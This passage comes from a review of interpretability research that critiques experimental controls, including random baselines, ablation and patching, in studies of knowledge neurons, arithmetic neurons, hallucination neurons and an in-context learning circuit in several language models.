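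They also object that the effects are too small. Suppressing the grammar neurons reduced accuracy from 100% to 94.8% on one set of sentences, and by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points on three others. For facts, they cite another group's tests, in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

Their last objection is that editing a fact can leave equivalent statements of it unchanged. They used ROME, which edits an MLP layer's weights instead of a few neurons' activations, to change Canada's capital to Rome in a larger GPT-2 model. The model then completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed a sentence beginning with "Ottawa" by calling it the capital of Canada. Another edit made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

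These objections do not rule out neurons that matter mainly for particular facts, and the low overlap between different types of fact suggests that some exist. The effects may also be small because other components can supply the same answer, as McGrath and colleagues found for factual prompts. The grammar result does undermine the argument that the small number of neurons involved is evidence of storage. The method returns two to five neurons because Dai and colleagues adjusted the threshold to produce that number. The failed edits challenge the word "knowledge" most directly, although ROME's failures are not evidence about the neurons that Dai and colleagues chose.

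*Knowledge Localization* (2024) revises the original idea, reporting that some facts have no fixed set of neurons. It proposes that the relevant neurons depend on the question as well as the fact, and that attention helps to select them. Dai and colleagues would tend to miss such neurons, because they kept only those shared by most wordings of a fact.

### Arithmetic in symbols, text and code

Arithmetic allows a stricter test of whether neurons depend on wording, because the same sum can appear as symbols, a word problem or Python code. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compares the neurons used for each form in Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. It builds on earlier evidence that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range.

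For each operation and format, they normally used 100 correctly solved prompts to choose neurons and another 100 to test them. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they considered only layers 16 and later, because probes could reliably read the answer only in the later layers. They used a gradient estimate to narrow each layer to 2,000 candidates, ranked these by actual patching, and kept the neurons that ranked highly in all three formats.

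The formats shared 784 neurons for addition. Three random selections of 500 neurons per layer would share about ten neurons across the same layers, so chance cannot explain the overlap. But Naganna and colleagues tested only arithmetic, so the neurons may also serve other tasks.

The researchers tested the shared neurons by mean ablation. They took the averages from a large separate set of sums and, because the formats differ in length, matched token positions by counting back from the end. When they kept only the shared neurons in the later layers, about 100 to 500 neurons per layer were enough to restore nearly full performance on addition and subtraction. Performance on multiplication and division improved more gradually. Ablating the shared neurons rapidly reduced performance, while ablating equally large random sets had little effect.

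These results concern only the last part of the calculation, because all attention heads and earlier layers stayed intact. The scoring method also inflates the circuit's score. Zero is set by a model with every head and neuron ablated, so even an empty circuit, which keeps its working heads and early layers, could score well above zero. The score divides the right answer's logit by the highest logit, so if the right answer has a logit of 18 and a wrong one has 20, the ratio is 0.9 even though the model gives the wrong answer.

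Naganna and colleagues also studied arithmetic problems that the model solved in one format but not in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons selected per layer, this corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication, while copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that most failures come from different activations in the same circuit, not from different circuits.

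The high success rate doesn't establish where the failure began. The copied activations come from layers where the answer is already becoming readable, so they may simply carry the answer into the failed run. If so, copying them would correct the output even if the error came from an earlier layer or an attention head.

The evidence for what each neuron does again comes from top-activating examples. Naganna and colleagues labelled each neuron with types of heuristic based on patterns in the sums that activated it most. For addition, 53.9% of the labelled neurons had exactly the same labels in all three formats, compared with about 5% when the researchers shuffled the labels. The labels are therefore consistent across formats, but they may leave out much of what the neurons respond to.

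### What random neurons should match

The random neurons in the arithmetic study matched the chosen ones only in number. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) uses the same kind of control, drawing neurons uniformly at random. This control is weak because a random neuron may be inactive on the test prompts. If ten chosen neurons are active on every prompt and a typical neuron is active on 5% of them, ablating ten random neurons removes only 0.5 active neurons per prompt on average.

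The size of a neuron's contribution to the residual stream is:

contribution size = |activation| · length of output vector

As with heads, a good baseline should match the number of neurons and their layers. For neurons, it should also match three other properties.

| Property | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Firing rate | Removing a neuron that is rarely active usually changes nothing |
| Activation size | A more strongly active neuron adds a larger vector |
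| Output weight | The same activation adds more if the output vector is longer |

A researcher can build many random sets by replacing each chosen neuron with one from the same layer that has a similar firing rate, activation size and output vector. With mean ablation, matching how much the activation varies is more important, because the ablation leaves the average in place.

*From Heads to Neurons* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, includes some of the needed controls. It compares its chosen neurons with those that are active most often and those with the highest average activation, but it draws its random comparison neurons from all layers.

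### Baselines that neurons passed and failed

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, report a clear pass. They looked for neurons that were strongly active on four prompts covering general knowledge, mathematics, coding and Chinese word problems. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, they found 90 "keystone neurons" among about 1.2 million. Their count includes individual channels of attention layers as well as MLP neurons. The table shows accuracy after they set the outputs to zero.

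| Neurons removed | General knowledge | Mathematics | Multilingual mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 49.6% | 79.2% | 53.2% |
| 90 keystone neurons | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 90 random neurons | 70.6% | 48.6% | 77.0% | 54.5% |

Removing neurons with large norms, random neurons from the same kinds of module, or much larger random sets did not reproduce the collapse either. This is strong evidence that the 90 neurons matter, but not that they are specialised, since removing them ruined every task. The model scored zero on the general knowledge questions, where guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so it had probably stopped giving usable answers.

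Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, obtained a less certain result for neurons that other researchers had linked to hallucination, in which a model confidently states false answers. They selected nine of the 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B and set them to zero, which lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%. Setting random neurons from the same layers to zero lowered it to 48.2%. The significance test compared the model without the selected neurons to the intact model, so it does not establish that the one-point difference between selected and random neurons is real. The drop in accuracy is also odd, because removing neurons that cause false answers should raise accuracy.

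The selection was not unique either. Across three datasets, 19 of 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron outside the selection. Cavus and colleagues used a probe that keeps as few neurons as possible, so when several carry the same information, it keeps one almost arbitrarily.

*NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026), another search for hallucination neurons, failed its random baseline. It ranked neurons by how differently they behaved before true and false answers, then trained probes on the few thousand highest-ranked neurons to predict which answers would be false. A probe score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

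| Neurons given to the probe | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Lowest-ranked | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |
| Random, average of 50 draws | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |

The selected neurons did better than the lowest-ranked ones, but slightly worse than random neurons in all three models, so the information must be spread widely.

Derogar Odolou and colleagues then tried much smaller sets of 4 to 256 neurons and compared each with 250 random sets from the same layers. On one collection of trivia questions, the selected neurons beat the random average at every size in all three models. On questions about common misconceptions, they never beat it in Qwen and beat it only at the smaller sizes in the other two models. The ranking can therefore help build a compact detector, but the researchers did not intervene on the neurons and do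 not claim that these neurons cause false answers.

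## The controls in one study of in-context learning

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) combines most of the controls described so far and also reports the tests that failed. It studies how a language model learns to label sentences from examples in its prompt. A prompt might list complaints, each followed by "bar", and compliments, each followed by "foo", and end with an unlabelled complaint, which the model should label "bar". The labels are arbitrary, so the model can only get the rule from the prompt.

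The study tested Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with up to twelve examples per prompt. Its measure, the margin, is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other label. For single-token labels, this equals the logit difference. A margin of 2 means the right label is about 7 times as probable as the other.

### The proposed mechanism

1. About twenty writer heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence (complaint or compliment) to the position of the label after it.
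2. At the end of the prompt, about ninety reader heads in the upper layers attend to labels whose stored class matches the new sentence, and copy those labels.
3. A gate, which is a direction in the residual stream, signals that some label has appeared more than once. Without this signal, the readers attend mostly to the first token and favour no label.
4. About two dozen heads, called brakes, lower the score of the most recent label, which the readers would otherwise favour.

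A further group, the copier heads in the last few layers, turns much of what the readers collect into scores for the labels.

### Changing one part of the prompt

Most of the experiments use pairs of prompts that differ in only one kind of place. Gao and Gao patched activations from one prompt into the other to find which activations carried the difference. They patched keys and values separately at the label positions, because keys help determine which positions a head attends to and values determine what it copies from them. The table shows changes in Qwen's margin.

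| Change to the prompt | Total effect | Keys of eight readers only | Values of eight readers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two labels throughout | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| Replace one sentence with one from the other class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |
| Replace one sentence with another from the same class | +0.08 | Within ±0.06 | Within ±0.06 |

The first two rows support the idea that a label's position stores the label in the values and the class of its sentence in the keys. The evidence for keys is weaker, because the eight readers' keys account for only about a fifth of the second effect. The main text attributes −2.35 of that effect to the keys of all heads in the reader layers, but the appendix lists the same figure as the effect of keys and values together.

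When Gao and Gao patched the keys and values at every label position in every layer, they reproduced the −7.18 exactly. The match was guaranteed because the two prompts differ only at those positions, so every other position then receives the same inputs as in the swapped prompt. A transformer with random weights would also produce an exact match, so the result is uninformative. A reviewer pointed this out, and the paper now treats the result as a check on the code.

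The same-class replacement tests whether the second effect comes from the class or from changing any sentence. It changed the margin by 0.08 on average (95% interval −0.07 to 0.23), far less than 2.87. But an interval that wide on 168 prompts implies a standard deviation of about 1, so individual replacements often moved the margin substantially, with increases and decreases cancelling out on average. Gao and Gao's conclusion that only the class affects the answer is therefore too strong.

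Gao and Gao credit Quirke's same-answer control as the source of the same-class replacement, but Quirke's control uses two prompts with the same answer and different computations. The same-class replacement is closer to Quirke's same-computation control, which keeps the task and changes the wording. This replacement therefore cannot rule out that a patch carries the answer instead of the information used to find it.

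### Random heads, random directions and fresh prompts

Gao and Gao compared each named group of heads with the same number of random heads from the same layers. They used one set of prompts to choose the heads and another to measure the effects below.

| Heads ablated | Change in margin | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 20 readers, Qwen | −0.74 | +0.02 |
| 24 brakes, Qwen | +1.39 | +0.22 |
| 20 readers, Llama | −0.56 | 0.00 |
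| 24 brakes, Llama | +1.90 | +0.12 |

These differences are too large to attribute to the number of heads, their layers or lucky selection. But the random heads were not matched for output size, so some may have written very little at the end of the prompt.

Sixteen early heads detect repeated labels, and ablating them lowered the gate signal from 18.3 to −0.3 on prompts with repeats. Ablating sixteen random heads left it at 17.5. A stricter control, ablating the sixteen heads with the highest induction scores, left it at 14.0, so the effect is not common to all heads that respond to repetition. However, the signal is about −21 on prompts without repeats, so the early heads account for only about half of the difference between prompts with and without repeats. Gao and Gao do not know what accounts for the rest.

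They also added the gate direction to prompts in which no label repeated. In three readers, this lowered the first token's attention score relative to the matching labels by 1.75 to 3.65. A random direction of the same length changed it by at most 0.2. Matching the length is essential. In an early test on a small transformer they had trained, they added too large a vector, and even a random direction made the margin collapse.

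That small transformer also served as a kind of null model. It was trained on prompts where the examples always predicted the answer, and it learned the task without developing a gate. Gao and Gao reasoned that a gate is useful only if relying on unrepeated labels is sometimes a mistake, so they trained new models on data that penalised this reliance. Four of five learned the task, and all four developed a gate signal, but adding or removing it only partly changed the answers, and the effects differed between models. Gao and Gao came up with this explanation after the first result, but the new training runs could have contradicted it.

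The fresh prompts drew on the same pools of sentences as the discovery prompts, so they cannot show whether the results depend on those sentences. Many of the original classes were surface patterns, such as invented words ending in "-om" or "-ak". A later test used natural classes, such as animals and food, and the named heads still accounted for most of the behaviour in Qwen.

Changing the number of examples was a harder test. Gao and Gao used prompts with twelve examples to fit a formula for how much attention each reader pays to matching labels. The formula predicted attention well when each class had one example, with a median error of 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama. With eighteen examples, the median error was 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama, although they had required it to be below 0.07. The total attention each reader paid to matching labels was nearly fixed, so extra examples divided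 it instead of increasing it. This limit was not apparent from the original fit.

### Writer heads that no ablation singled out

The writer heads did not pass the random-head test, because ablating six named ones had no more effect than ablating six random heads from the same layers. No single writer head accounted for more than 5% of the effect of changing a sentence's class, but patching the top twenty together accounted for 64% to 92% of it.

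These results are compatible if many heads write the same information, because the others can supply it when six are ablated. But it remains uncertain which heads write it. Patching shows that twenty heads carry information about the class, and the ablation does not show that the model depends on the six named heads more than on their neighbours.

Gao and Gao provide better evidence for this step by testing the direction the writers use. They took prompts with classes that the model cannot normally learn from examples, such as whether a word has an odd or even number of letters, and added a class direction to the labels and to the final sentence. Accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. Adding the direction in only one of the two places, or adding random directions, had almost no effect. The rest of the model can therefore use this information, whichever heads normally supply it.

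### From 67 heads to 189

To test whether the named heads are sufficient, Gao and Gao kept them intact at the end of the prompt and replaced every other head's output there. They replaced no outputs at earlier positions, where the writer heads store information, so this tests only how the model reads that information.

The first version kept 67 heads and replaced the rest with their average outputs on ordinary text. Later versions took the replacement outputs from a matched prompt and kept a larger set of heads. The table shows the margins in Qwen for two kinds of label, rare words such as "zorp" and short symbols such as "foo". The paper reports the later results as changes from the intact model, so the table's figures for those versions are the intact margins plus the reported changes.

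| Heads kept | Replacement | Rare words | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 1.13 | 0.55 |
| 67 named | Ordinary-text average | −0.79 | −0.88 |
| Random set of the same size | Ordinary-text average | −0.83 | −0.79 |
| None | Ordinary-text average | −0.82 | −0.81 |
| 79 named | Matched prompt | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Random set of similar size | Matched prompt | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| None | Matched prompt | 0.19 | −0.14 |
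| 189 named | Matched prompt | 2.40 | 1.44 |
| Random set of the same size | Matched prompt | 0.16 | −0.09 |

In the first test, the 67 heads did no better than random heads or no heads. Gao and Gao attribute this to the replacement values, which were 2.5 times further from the heads' normal outputs than averages over the task's own prompts were. Replacing about a thousand heads this way put the later layers in a state that never normally occurs. This explanation is reasonable, because a test in which every set scores about the same cannot distinguish a good circuit from a bad one.

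Gao and Gao's first matched replacement had a different fault, which was that it took activations from the next prompt in the file, often the same prompt with different labels. The replacement carried the same rule on symbol prompts, which helped the circuit, and the opposite rule on prompts with meaningful labels. After they corrected this, the 79-head circuit's result on symbols fell from 0.49 above the intact model to 0.28 below it. An appendix still reports that a 91-head set scores 0.46 above the intact model on symbols, which is hard to reconcile with the corrected result.

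They found twelve of the 79 heads by ablating the unnamed heads in the first 28 layers one at a time. Similar searches on prompts with meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", found another 110. Before the search of the last eight layers, they predicted that it would add at most ten heads, but it added 37. The final set of 189 heads is 16% of Qwen's 1,152 heads.

### Does the larger circuit match the model?

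With 189 heads, the margin was more than twice that of the intact model. Mueller and colleagues recommend measuring separately how well a circuit performs a task and how closely it matches the model. The 189-head circuit performs the task much better than a random set of heads does, but it matches the intact model less closely. Its margins differ from the model's by 1.26 and 0.89, while the random set's differ by 0.98 and 0.64. The 79-head circuit is closer to the model than either, by the faithfulness formula that Wang and colleagues used.

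The circuit overshoots the full model's margin because the late heads it leaves out lower the margin on balance. Gao and Gao call the circuit complete within the layers that matter because removing the remaining late heads does not lower the margin. This test is one-sided because it does not account for heads that lower the margin, which are also part of what the model does, as the negative name movers are in IOI.

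The circuit matched the model better when the labels were meaningful words. Gao and Gao ran each prompt with its labels in both orders to separate the examples' influence from that of the words' meanings. The examples contributed 2.87 to the intact model's margin. Keeping only the circuit's 189 heads lowered this contribution by 0.16, with an interval that includes zero, while keeping 189 random heads removed all of it. But when they set the other heads to average outputs instead, the circuit overshot the intact model's value by 0.97.

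They then tested the same 189 heads in an instruction-tuned version of Qwen, without searching again. The heads kept 79% of the examples' contribution, while a random set kept none. This is the best evidence that the enlarged set is more than a product of the search, because none of its heads had been chosen using that model.

### The cost of enlarging a circuit after it fails

Adding heads until a circuit passes makes the final pass less informative. Keeping every head would always reproduce the model, and searching for heads whose removal hurts performance will tend to find whatever the circuit lacks. The random sets show that size alone does not explain the improvement, but nobody had improved those sets by searching. A fairer comparison would start with 67 random heads, apply the same searches and add the same number of heads. If the resulting set performed equally well, the searches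 would explain the performance, and this test would give little support to the roles that Gao and Gao assigned to the original heads.

Gao and Gao also changed the replacement values and the set of heads between the first and second tests in the table. They give no corrected result for the original 67 heads on these prompts, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the added heads.

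Such choices can change the conclusion as well as the score. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran circuit searches for IOI in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of published settings and turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and location. Only 7,561 combinations produced a circuit. The statements differed in 73% of pairs of circuits, and one of the two most common statements placed the behaviour in the early layers while the other placed it in the late layers. Part of the disagreement came from circuit size, but location still differed in 27% of pairs of equal-sized circuits.

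Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run and drafted abstracts for both possible outcomes. Gao and Gao wrote down predictions before several of their later experiments and reported the ones that failed, which gives some of the same protection. But they kept changing the definition of the circuit. A researcher who has to enlarge a circuit can partly restore that protection by fixing the new set of components and the replacement values, then testing them on a model or task not used in the revision. The experiment on the instruction-trained model comes close to such a test.

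### Why they describe populations

Ablating any single reader in Qwen lowered the margin by no more than 0.09, but ablating twenty together lowered it by 0.74. In Llama, 271 of the 288 heads tested one at a time changed the margin by no more than 0.03, yet ablating the 24 highest-ranked brakes together raised it by 1.90. Gao and Gao therefore describe groups of heads by what they read and write, rather than offer a minimal set. They did not run Wang and colleagues' conditional minimality test, which removes other heads first, so some individual readers might still have passed it.

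The study attributes these large populations to the small direct effect of each head. No head in Qwen adds more than 0.2 directly to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 would need at least seven heads. But this limit cannot explain why there are about ninety readers, because it applies only to what heads write directly to the output, and the readers act mostly through later layers. On prompts with an average margin of 0.68, attention in the reader layers contributed only 0.14 directly, while attention in the last six layers contributed 0.66. Two heads that encode the class of the final sentence carry 40% of the effect of changing that class, almost entirely through later components.

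Gao and Gao tested the explanation by ablating seventeen of the twenty reader heads and amplifying the other three. With rare-word labels, ablating the seventeen lowered the margin by 0.89. Multiplying the outputs of the remaining three by four reduced this drop to 0.46, but multiplying them by eight gave a worse result. The ablated heads therefore supplied information as well as strength. Gao and Gao accept this conclusion and leave open why training spreads the work across so many heads.

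Other behaviours can depend on far fewer heads. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found that a few late heads carry subject-verb agreement, and that one head often accounts for more than half of the effect. None of the models had the same top three heads after 2,000 training steps as after 143,000. Even a small circuit may therefore be easier to describe by its function than by a fixed list of heads.

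### What three models add

Gao and Gao count a result as replicated if the effect has the same sign in another model, its interval excludes zero and the control shows no clear effect. The size of the effect can differ. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes the kinds of similarity that such a replication might involve. Components in two models might have the same function, or similar positions, connections or development during training, and evidence for one kind of similarity does not establish the others.

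The readers' function replicates well across models, but their connections differ. Patching in the outputs of twenty readers from a prompt with one sentence's class changed reproduced about 60% of the change's effect in Qwen, all of it in SmolLM3 and about half in Llama. Patching random heads reproduced little of the effect in the two models for which the paper reports that comparison. In Qwen and SmolLM3, much of the readers' effect passes through later attention heads and MLP layers, but blocking those routes in Llama did not reduce it.

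The evidence for the gate is also uneven. Adding the gate direction raised the margin in all three models, and removing it from the readers' inputs reversed part of that rise. Ablating the heads that detect repeated labels shifted the gate signal in the expected direction in all three models, but changed the margin as predicted only in Qwen.

The effects also differ between models by more than the factor of three that the paper gives as the maximum. Replacing a sentence with one from the other class changed the margin by 2.87 in Qwen, 0.33 in SmolLM3 and 0.23 in Llama, though different sets of prompts may explain part of this. The paper's summary divides the mechanism into 13 links and marks several as not tested in Llama. It also classes some links as consequences of the transformer design, so finding those in another transformer adds little evidence.

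Replication in three models makes it unlikely that the readers and brakes are peculiar to Qwen. It is weaker evidence against a shared error, because the same researchers used the same kinds of prompts and interventions each time. Similar findings from other teams make such an error less likely. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* proposes a similar sequence, in which a model encodes each text, merges it with its label and later retrieves the labels of similar texts. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) studied a different task and found context-matching heads in several model families, including Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM3-3B. Ablating these heads impaired learning from the prompt, and that study also used random heads as a control.
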